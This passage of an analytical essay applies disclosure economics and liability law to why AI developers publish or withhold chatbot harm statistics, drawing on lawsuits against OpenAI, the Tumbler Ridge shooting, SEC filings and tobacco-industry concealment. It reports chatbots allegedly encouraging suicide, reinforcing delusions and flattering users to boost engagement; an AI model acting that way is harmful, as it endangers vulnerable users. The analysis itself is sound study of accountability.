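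A company that claims ignorance can also reveal that it had the information all along. Kwon describes cases in which investors learn bad news from another source and managers then release information showing that matters aren't as bad as investors feared. The managers must have been withholding that information. Similarly, if an AI developer responded to a damaging newspaper investigation the next morning with a reassuring statistic covering the previous two years, it would appear to have had the statistic already. If the response took several months, the company might have started counting only because of the investigation.

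### When outsiders can't check the figure

Grossman points out that anyone with a scale can check a seller's claim about a diamond's weight, but nobody can check a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", partly because it isn't clear what "best" means. A developer's claim to have the safest chatbot is like the doctor's. A harm rate is as precise as the diamond's weight, but only someone with access to users' private conversations can check it.

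If nobody can check harm figures and nobody punishes false ones, the most dangerous company can publish the same number as the safest, so customers have to ignore both. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the American word for a bad used car. A developer with a low harm rate then gains little from publishing, so its silence is no sign of a bad product.

An AI developer that invents a statistic risks a fraud case, and its own employees might expose it. But it can shift the result considerably without lying, by changing its definition of harm or the sensitivity of the software that detects it. Customers have good reason to doubt a favourable figure when they can't see how the company arrived at it, and their doubt reduces what the company gains by publishing.

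Milgrom's result requires accurate figures and a buyer who can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". An auditor could perhaps confirm a single suicide-related rate, but it would be far harder to confirm that a company with hundreds of internal measurements has left out nothing unfavourable.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports his best results, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a developer published the best 3 of 20 similar safety results, a buyer should assume the other 17 are no better than the worst of those 3. But a member of the public who sees 3 results usually doesn't know whether there were 20 or only 3.

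Grossman suggests that a seller can prove quality by offering a warranty instead of publishing figures. If a carmaker promises to cover the full cost of any breakdown, the buyer no longer needs to know how often its cars break down. A seller that offers less than full cover reveals that its product is worse than it would like buyers to think.

Warranties work poorly for the most serious chatbot harms. The two sides would have to agree on whether the product had failed, which is hard because a suicide usually has several causes. No payment can make up for a death either. Even for ordinary products, Grossman was surprised that sellers don't offer warranties more often, and he observed that people can buy health insurance, but not usually from their doctor.

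### When a lower figure may not mean a safer product

Customers could rank the five companies because all five used the same measure. Real AI developers use different measures, so nobody can tell from OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures which chatbot is safer.

A common definition of harm wouldn't make developers' statistics fully comparable, because their users differ too. A companion app that attracts many lonely people could have a higher rate of distress than a coding assistant even if it gave much better answers. Its developer might not publish the rate because it expects readers to blame the product for troubles its users already had.

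Milgrom defines one piece of evidence as more favourable than another if it raises a person's estimate of quality more, whatever that person believed beforehand. This requires the evidence to be relatively more likely when the product is good. For example, a period without failures is good news about a machine because reliable machines have more such periods.

A low harm count may not meet this condition. Suppose that 60% of developers with safe products would report a low count because their users rarely come to harm, and 60% of developers with dangerous products would report one because they barely search for harm. A low count is then equally likely from either kind of developer, so a reader can't use it to tell them apart. Milgrom calls such evidence neutral.

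If customers can't tell whether a low reported rate of harm reflects a safe product or a poor search for harm, a company with a low rate can't improve its reputation by publishing it, and its competitors face no pressure to publish theirs. Companies' rates of faulty responses to the same kinds of users would be easier to compare than their rates of user distress, but no developer has published a rate of faulty responses in real conversations.

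### How people read silence

Even if all the other premises held, unravelling would still depend on people treating silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of whether they do. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high guess, whatever the true number was.

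In theory, every sender whose number is 2 or higher should report it, and receivers should guess 1 when a sender stays silent. If receivers guess 2.5 instead, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent. If those two numbers are equally common, the silent senders' average is 1.5, so the receivers' guess is one point too high.

Real players behaved much the same way. Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. Jin and colleagues asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and their answers were accurate on average. Senders who withheld more did so because they expected receivers to be trusting.

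The experiment is informative because its rules guaranteed the argument's other premises. The sender always knew the number, reporting it was free, lying was impossible, and everyone used the same scale. The receivers knew all of this, yet many still guessed too favorably when the sender stayed silent. The stakes were small, though, and a parent choosing a chatbot for a child might think harder than a volunteer in an experiment.

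*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared sales of salad dressing in New York supermarkets before and after an American law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, every low-fat dressing already had a label, but most of the fattier ones did not. The fat content of the unlabelled dressings varied widely, so the producers of the less fatty ones had passed up a chance to distinguish them from the fattiest.

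The fattiest salad dressings lost market share once the law forced every producer to label its dressings. Shoppers who had already assumed the worst about unlabeled bottles would have learned nothing bad from the new labels. The producers knew how much fat their dressings contained, labels were cheap, and a laboratory could check them. The most likely reason the fattiest dressings had gone unlabeled is therefore that shoppers did not assume the worst about them. The new labels may also have made shoppers pay more attention to fat, which would account for some of the change in market share.

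Chatbot users are probably even less likely to treat silence as bad news. Supermarket shoppers could see labeled and unlabeled bottles on the same shelf, but nobody sees a harm rate when choosing a chatbot. Jin and colleagues found the excess trust among players who didn't get repeated feedback. Chatbot users get no such feedback, because they never learn a silent developer's true harm rate.

Many users also don't know that such a figure could exist. Grossman argued that a buyer who wants a few specific facts can ask for them, and that disclosure laws are most useful when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". A parent may ask whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers, but is unlikely to ask what share of teenage users show signs of suicidal planning each week.

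Even users who draw the right conclusion may not act on it. A programmer who uses a chatbot to fix code has little reason to switch just because it responds badly to people with delusions. A pensioner who loses savings to a fraudster using a chatbot may never have been a customer of the company that developed it. The theory assumes that the people who care about quality are the ones who decide whether to buy.

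Some companies will publish even if not all customers are sceptical. Suppose that half the customers of the five companies reason carefully, while the other half always assume that a silent company has the average rate of 3. Companies A, B and C still publish. But if D and E stay silent, careful customers assume a rate of 4.5 and the others assume 3, for an average of 3.75. Company D looks better at 3.75 than at its true rate of 4, so it stays silent, and the unravelling stops with the rates of the two worst companies still hidden.

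Researchers can also benefit companies that stay silent. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's percentages to every other chatbot, which in effect assumed that silent developers had the same rate as OpenAI. A developer whose true rate is twice as high therefore looks better than it would if it published its own figure.

### What explains the present record

Before October 2025, the general silence could be explained well by developers not knowing their own harm rates, but this is now a poor explanation for the largest developers. In Dye's model, more companies publish as outsiders become more confident that the companies know their rates. OpenAI's post that October should have raised that confidence, yet seven months later Google had still published no comparable suicide figures for Gemini.

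The trusting audience explains Google's silence better. Few people ask Google for a figure or think worse of Gemini for lacking one. There is also no common measure, so if Google published a figure of 0.10%, readers couldn't tell whether Gemini was safer than ChatGPT, Gemini had different users, or Google had searched less carefully for harm. Publishing would expose Google to legal risk and bad headlines and earn it little credit.

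OpenAI's failure to update its figures needs a different explanation, because OpenAI has shown that it can produce them. Smith's rule of thumb is that when managers clearly have the information, the more likely reason for their silence is that disclosure would harm the company. If OpenAI published the figures again, plaintiffs could cite a trend and newspapers could report a new total. OpenAI could also expect a fairly small penalty for saying nothing, since most people had probably forgotten an update was missing.

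The theory is less able to explain why OpenAI published at all. In the simple models, the company with the best figure publishes first, but nobody knows whether OpenAI's rates are better than its competitors'. Companies in other industries also release bad news more often than these models predict. Smith suggests that managers may do so because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits over late disclosure.

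How much a reader should infer from silence depends on its cause. If companies stay silent because nobody asks for figures, both safe and dangerous ones will do so, and Google's silence is only weak evidence that Gemini is unsafe. OpenAI's missing update is somewhat stronger evidence of bad news, because the company already has a method for producing the figures, Platformer publicly asked for new ones, and a clear fall in the share of users in crisis would have been worth announcing.

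## How liability affects measuring and publishing harm

Smith's model of disclosure treats the cost of publishing as a single number. For an AI developer, that cost depends largely on how lawyers can use a harm figure in court. Lawyers can also make extensive use of figures the company never published, so deciding to measure harm at all is often riskier than deciding to publish the results.

### How a harm figure reaches a jury

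In the earlier example, 1,000 of the companion app's 20,000 weekly users sent messages of despair. Suppose the developer counts these users in January, shows its executives the number and changes nothing. In June, a user kills himself after the chatbot encouraged him to, and his parents sue.

During discovery, the parents' lawyers ask for every internal analysis of suicidal conversations. The company has to hand over the January count even if it never published it. Confidential legal advice is exempt, but a company can't protect an ordinary safety report by copying in a lawyer. It also can't lawfully delete the report once it expects a lawsuit. The jury will probably see the figure, because the court rules that exclude most second-hand statements don't apply to a company's own statements when its opponent wants to use them.

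The lawyers use the count to prove notice, meaning that the company knew of the danger before the injury. The count must therefore predate the injury. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates don't prove what the company knew in April 2025, when Adam Raine, a California teenager, killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT.

The plaintiff's lawyers must also show that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable company would have expected harm of this kind. A count of users in despair can help show this even if it doesn't identify the user who died. When 5% of users express despair in a single week, the company would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a suicidal user. It can still argue that the count describes its users' distress and not its chatbot's answers.

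A manufacturer must warn users about dangers in its product that it knows of or should know of, so the company may have had a duty to warn if the danger was foreseeable. The parents would rely on this duty. American law also sometimes requires a few people, such as psychotherapists, to protect others from a dangerous patient. That duty is much narrower because courts rarely hold one person responsible for another's crimes, but lawsuits over mass shootings depend on a similar duty.

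The parents still have to prove that the missing warning or a faulty design contributed to their son's death. The January count is little help with that because it includes no information specific to him.

A company's knowledge of harm can matter when plaintiffs seek punitive damages, which punish the company on top of compensating them. In California, plaintiffs must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. An alarming figure that executives read and ignored would be strong evidence of such disregard. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the smaller sum. If Ford had never run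 the tests, the plaintiffs would have had a weaker case, even though the car would have been just as dangerous.

Publishing the figure adds a further risk because American plaintiffs usually have to set out a plausible case before they get any discovery, and they can use a published figure to support it. Their lawyers can also use the figure to work out which internal documents to request.

### How publishing can help in court

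A company can defend itself by showing that it warned people. If the companion app had told every new user that its chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal thoughts, the parents would find it harder to argue that nobody warned their son.

But a statistic on a company blog is a poor warning, because a court would ask whether it reached the user and described the danger. OpenAI's October post didn't say how often ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring of 2025 the website carried a small notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Even a clear warning doesn't always excuse a design that the company could reasonably have made safer, and it doesn't protect a stranger whom a user attacks.

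American federal courts don't let plaintiffs use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove fault, because allowing this would discourage improvements. But many of these courts admit a company's own studies of what went wrong. A developer that quietly retrains its model after a death may therefore be legally safer than one that first counts how many other users were affected.

The idea that disclosing bad news early reduces later legal claims comes from research on company earnings. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, studied 93 companies on the Nasdaq stock market. They gave advance notice of about 25% of their large negative earnings surprises, but of less than 10% of their other results. Skinner argued that managers disclose bad news early partly to limit lawsuits. Shareholders sue over what they overpaid for stock while the company hid bad news, and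 fewer people overpay if the company discloses it sooner.

Later studies give a more mixed picture. *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (Skinner, 1997) found that early disclosure was more common in the quarters that led to lawsuits, probably because the news in those quarters was worse. But companies that disclosed earlier tended to settle for less. *Does Disclosure Deter or Trigger Litigation?* (Field, Lowry and Shu, 2005) tried to correct for the severity of the news, and found no evidence that disclosure triggers lawsuits and some evidence that it deters certain kinds. However, *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies disclosed less after shareholders sued them, so their managers apparently didn't conclude that more openness would protect them.

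This research on earnings disclosure probably makes publishing harm statistics look safer for an AI developer than it is. Earnings become public within weeks whatever the manager does, so the manager mostly chooses the timing, but a harm rate may never become public, particularly if nobody calculates it.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed that requiring companies to disclose whatever they know about the dangers of their products can leave the public knowing less, because it makes companies less willing to investigate those dangers.

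In a simple example, a company's chatbot is equally likely to be safe or risky. A risky one causes $20 million of harm a year, and a safe one causes none. Customers would pay a total of $100 million a year if they knew the chatbot was safe, $80 million if they knew it was risky, and $90 million if they didn't know. A $2 million study would show which it is. For now, the company doesn't have to compensate anyone for the harm.

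If the company is allowed to withhold bad results, the study is a good investment. Half the time the results are good, and the company publishes them and earns $100 million. The other half, the results are bad, and the company withholds them but still earns $90 million, because customers assume it never ran a study. The company earns $95 million on average, or $93 million after paying for the study, compared with $90 million without it.

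If the law requires the company to publish whatever the study finds, the company earns either $100 million or $80 million, depending on the result. That averages $90 million, or $88 million after paying for the study. The company does better by not running the study, so customers learn nothing about the harm.

The difference would remain even if customers were more suspicious. If they treated every silent company as risky and paid it only $80 million, a company free to keep quiet would gain even more from the study, earning an average of $88 million instead of $80 million.

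Polinsky and Shavell find that a duty to disclose can be better than voluntary disclosure. It makes better use of the information companies already have, which may outweigh the loss of information it discourages them from collecting. Which effect is larger depends on how much a company would have learned anyway from running its business.

Suppose a $10 million repair would make a company's risky chatbot safe, but customers can't see whether the company has made it. If the company isn't liable for harm, it has no reason to pay for the repair. If it is liable, its costs depend on what a court asks about what the company knew.

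| The company must pay for | Average cost without the study | Average cost with the study | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from risks it knew about | $0 | $7 million | Don't study |
| Harm from risks it knew or should have known about | $10 million | $7 million | Study |
| All harm its product causes | $10 million | $7 million | Study |

The $7 million is the cost of the study plus a 50% chance of paying for the repair. The $10 million is a 50% chance of paying for $20 million of harm.

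Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from its product even if it was careful. It is liable whether or not it knew of the danger, so it has a reason to find the danger and fix it. Shavell set out this reasoning in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Polinsky and Shavell add that compulsory disclosure makes no difference under strict liability. Customers who expect full compensation will pay as much for a risky product as for a safe one, so the company gains nothing by hiding the risk.

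The middle row gives the same result only if courts can tell when a company should have run a study. That is fairly easy for car crashes, which manufacturers have studied for decades, but it was much harder for chatbot delusions in 2024, when hardly anyone had measured them.

Strict liability also works only if injured people collect compensation. If they recovered a quarter of the harm on average, the company's expected bill without the study would fall from $10 million to $2.5 million, and skipping the study would again be cheaper. Many victims of chatbot harm could fail to collect, because the cause of a suicide is hard to prove and a family may never see the conversations.

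It is also unsettled whether strict liability covers chatbots. In the United States it applies to products but generally not to services or to the ideas in a book. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a George Mason University slide deck, explains that if chatbots were classed as products, a well-developed body of law that some consider "highly punitive" would apply to them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. One journalist called the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", a reference to the lawsuits that exposed cigarette companies' internal research.

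### What OpenAI measured before the lawsuits

OpenAI's record before 2025 partly fits the theory. Some employees had seen the danger years earlier. In 2020 OpenAI was supplying its language model to Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many users had fallen in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A plaintiff could use that statement as strong evidence of foreseeability.

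OpenAI stopped working with Replika but didn't start counting such conversations. It did measure usage, and from early 2023 an outside firm tracked how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. In April 2025 OpenAI tested several versions of an update and chose one that made users more likely to return daily, although the team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought it flattered people too much. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It had no finished test for flattery at the time, whereas Anthropic had developed one in 2022. This would help a plaintiff argue that OpenAI should have known about the problem, because Anthropic had shown that such a test was possible.

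None of this proves that OpenAI avoided measuring harm for legal reasons. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and don't report any lawyer advising against it. OpenAI was growing fast and may simply have measured what helped it grow. It also chose to study emotional dependence with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the autumn of 2024, which a company determined not to learn about harm would not have done.

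Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company published its estimates two months later. Fear of lawsuits alone doesn't easily explain that timing either. By then OpenAI faced public accusations that it didn't know or care what was happening to its users, so ignorance had become embarrassing as well as doubtful legal protection. Liability may therefore discourage a company from measuring a harm until someone sues over it, and encourage measurement afterwards.

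A company that looks for harm also has to act on what it finds, in practice, and that takes staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. If software flags a message and nobody reads it in time, that message could be used as evidence against the company in a later trial.

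### The suicide and delusion cases

The Raines brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that the company's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that OpenAI never stopped the conversations. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it.

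Both sides took their numbers from records of the same conversations, so a jury would have no figures from other conversations to compare them with. If OpenAI published how often ChatGPT responds badly to suicidal users, jurors could judge whether the responses in this case were a rare failure or the product's normal behaviour. It isn't clear in advance which side that would help.

After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That statement is weak evidence of what the company knew when Adam died, but anyone harmed later in a long conversation can cite it as proof that OpenAI already knew about the problem.

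More suits followed, including one from November 2025 in which the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleges that an upgraded ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm McGuireWoods. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

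OpenAI responded that month by asking people to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out important facts about complicated lives. It also promised to respect the private information in the cases and to keep improving ChatGPT whatever the outcome in court.

The group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026, according to the local news report *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). One of the newest cases is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and that the chatbot led his son to believe a character like his was bound to suffer. Courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI is legally responsible for any of these deaths.

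Coordinating the 33 cases makes the company's internal harm figures more consequential, because the plaintiffs can share discovery, and a damaging document that one legal team finds can be used in all of them. Coordination also makes it harder for the company to defend not knowing about the harm, since a judge who sees dozens of similar complaints together may ask why the company didn't notice the pattern.

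State governments are suing OpenAI over its statements about safety as well as its omissions. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits that share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The attorneys general allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents, even though whistleblowers and internal watchdogs had given it reason to know better. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

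If these claims succeed, it will be riskier for a company to make a reassuring statement when it holds figures that contradict it. That would benefit the public by discouraging selective disclosure. But a company can also reduce the risk by making vaguer statements, or by not holding figures that a court could compare with its statements.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, Canada, for conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar shot dead two family members at home and six people at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, then killed herself.

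O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to a Canadian minister why the company had not referred the shooter's account to the police. Its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a method and a time. It would have referred the account under the new criteria. After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI also discovered that she had opened a second account.

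The plaintiffs, however, allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered its user a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. According to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026), the first seven families claimed that the company kept quiet to protect its reputation and its planned stock-market listing. They also allege that she didn't evade any safeguard to open the second account, because none existed. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, without conceding that the law required the company to do so.

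Thirty more people sued OpenAI in September (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then announced its own suit (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026).

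According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health care, schools and gun laws. The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that some families could recover very little under British Columbia's wrongful death rules. The location of a trial can therefore affect a developer's incentive to look for danger. In the chatbot example, not knowing about the danger is cheaper for the developer if the court awards a quarter of the harm, but not if it awards all of it.

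On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 suits. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) sets out the arguments. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for some users, including the shooter. He relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which established the California rule that psychotherapists must protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the constitutional right to free speech protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games.

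The judge has not yet ruled on the motion. In early December, OpenAI lost a related dispute over whether the shooter's thousands of messages to ChatGPT should stay secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

A woman is also suing OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The claim that it couldn't have known is much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because software had flagged the shooter's account and staff had read it. A company that is better at spotting dangerous users will more often have known about one who goes on to kill.

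Courts could reduce this problem by asking what a reasonable developer would have detected, not only what the defendant did detect. A developer that never scanned for threats would then have no legal advantage over OpenAI. But this standard would require companies to read more private conversations and report more people to the police, some of them innocent. The public may not want that.

Liability is a smaller problem for statistics than for individual warnings. A company can have software classify an anonymous sample of chats, as Anthropic did with emotional conversations, and estimate how many users discuss violence without any employee learning which users are dangerous. The estimate could still prove that the company knew of a general problem, but not that staff read a particular person's plans and did nothing, which is the most damaging allegation against OpenAI.

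### What investors have to be told

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if it would matter to investors, so harm to users counts only if it could affect the company. For uncertain events, the Supreme Court ruled in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh how likely an event is against how much it would affect the company. If a business with $400 billion in yearly revenue pays $40 million to settle lawsuits over a dozen deaths, the payment is 0.01% of its revenue, and the company could reasonably judge that it isn't material.

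Companies also face less liability for silence than for a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that under the main anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over a half-truth but not over pure silence, even about something the company had to disclose. The SEC can still enforce the disclosure requirement.

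A common half-truth is to describe a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse of users' data as only a possibility when it already knew of a case. A federal appeals court later let investors sue Facebook on similar grounds. Other appeals courts apply the principle more narrowly. The Supreme Court took up the Facebook case in 2024 but dismissed it without deciding the question.

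This rule gives AI developers another reason not to measure harm. A company that has never checked can honestly say, "Our chatbot may give harmful answers to vulnerable users." That statement may become a half-truth if an internal report shows that the chatbot gave thousands of such answers last month. The company could avoid this problem by disclosing the number or by never commissioning the report.

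*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of AI's harm appears in these filings. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used AI models to sort the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types, such as discrimination, privacy violations and false information. The comparison covers the 1,901 incidents for which a company involved filed both before and after the incident.

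| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors, malfunctions and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose the risk of a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. Customers can sue over a car crash, for example, but people usually can't sue because the public is slightly worse informed. The researchers didn't measure costs, however, so some of the undisclosed harms may also have been expensive for the companies.

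This explanation works less well for chatbots, because their users can sue. Tesla discloses the risk that drivers will rely too much on its driver-assistance software, but Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Snap mostly don't disclose similar risks from their chatbots. The companies' size may be part of the reason, since a lawsuit that would alarm a small firm's investors is trivial for Alphabet.

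Even the disclosed half contains little information about harm. A reader of the filings would learn that AI can go wrong, but not how often it had. An incident counts as covered if a filing mentions its general type, and almost half of the matches that Allmendinger and colleagues checked relied on a broad sentence about the company's AI as a whole. When Google's Gemini told a student to die in November 2024, the incident counted as covered because Alphabet had already mentioned that type of risk. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

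Disclosure has spread quickly. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies seldom seem to have been responding to their own failures. Companies began disclosing a type of risk on 972 occasions, and only 6% of these followed an incident of that type involving the same company in the previous year. Most of the 972 came after ChatGPT's release, when AI risks became a standard subject in annual reports.

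The databases rely on news coverage, so they miss harms that no journalist noticed, including most of what happens in private conversations. An omission also doesn't show that a company broke the law, since the risk may not have been material. Filings could still be a good place for harm statistics. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an earlier study that found that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Operators had to publish those records whether or not investors would have considered them important.

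The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not filing regular reports with the SEC. OpenAI appears in more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Developers come under the disclosure rules when they sell shares to the public, and Anthropic began that process in 2026 by filing an S-1, the registration statement for new shares. Investors have stronger rights over a registration statement than over an annual report, because they can sue if it omits a material fact that the law required, even if nothing else in it is misleading. Leaving out harm to users is therefore riskier in an S-1 than in an annual report, but only if the harm is large enough to matter to investors.

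## Tobacco companies and the concealment of harm data

American cigarette companies hid evidence that their products were harmful for decades, and lawsuits later forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents. Researchers can use those documents to roughly test whether concealing harm benefits a company.

### The Frank Statement

In 1953 newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice. The presidents of five cigarette companies met that December to plan a joint response. A federal judge later found that the companies agreed at the meeting that none of them would "seek a competitive advantage" by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than the others', according to *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a government brief to the Supreme Court by Katyal, West and colleagues. Unravelling starts when the company with the safest product reveals that it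 is safer, which the five had agreed not to do.

On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. *TIRC Announced*, a document in the University of California's tobacco archive, reproduces the text. The companies wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health", and promised to pay for research led by a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity". They also disputed the statistics linking smoking with lung cancer, arguing that these could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life.

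The judge found that the companies already knew of many carcinogens in cigarette smoke. In public, they kept calling the link with cancer an open question for more than 40 years. Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations for the industry's Tobacco Institute, described the strategy in a 1972 memo as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" (SourceWatch, quoting the judgment). A senior Philip Morris executive said the doubt gave smokers a "psychological crutch" to keep smoking.

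### Research under lawyers' control

The companies knew much more about nicotine than public researchers did. British American Tobacco, which owned Brown & Williamson, paid a laboratory in Geneva to study the drug. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote in an internal memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". *The Role of Nicotine in Cigarette Design* reproduces the passage.

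A committee under the Surgeon General, America's chief public health official, was then preparing the first official report on smoking and had asked the companies for relevant information. The companies didn't pass on what they knew about nicotine. The Surgeon General didn't declare nicotine addictive until 1988, 25 years after Yeaman's memo.

In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a scientist at Philip Morris, found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to get nicotine. The company stopped him from publishing the result and closed his laboratory in 1984.

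Lawyers made many of the decisions about what tobacco companies researched and published. According to a 1985 memo described in the Los Angeles Times' *RJR Lawyers Quashed Research, Memo Says*, lawyers at R.J. Reynolds generally kept research on smoking and health out of the company's own laboratories and chose the outside projects and researchers themselves. Guardino and Daynard searched once-secret documents for *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"* and found that lawyers had told scientists not to publish damaging results. The lawyers also tried to make sensitive papers look like confidential legal advice. The companies jointly paid for studies designed to produce favourable results, using accounts that lawyers managed, and then cited the studies without mentioning who had paid for them.

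This is much stronger evidence of deliberate ignorance than anything yet known about an AI developer. But the tobacco companies also left records of their efforts to avoid leaving evidence. In 1969 Murray Senkus, the research director at R.J. Reynolds, wrote to the legal department that if defending lawsuits required it, "we will promptly remove all such reports from our files". Lawyers for the state of Minnesota read the letter out in court in 1998. The Associated Press noted that nothing presented that day suggested the company had removed any reports. According to the Department of Justice, a court penalised Philip Morris in 2004 for destroying evidence in a later case.

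### How the documents came out

A few internal documents emerged at a trial in 1988, including one from 1952 in which a Philip Morris scientist had given low priority to research on whether smoke causes cancer. A lawyer speaking for two of the companies told the Los Angeles Times (1988), "There are no smoking guns." The jury awarded a dead smoker's husband $400,000, but an appeals court overturned the award and the family never collected it.

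The more damaging leak came from Merrell Williams, who stole papers while working for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes how Mississippi's attorney general and a lawyer working with him passed the papers to Congress. An unknown source calling himself "Mr. Butts" sent a set of them to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco.

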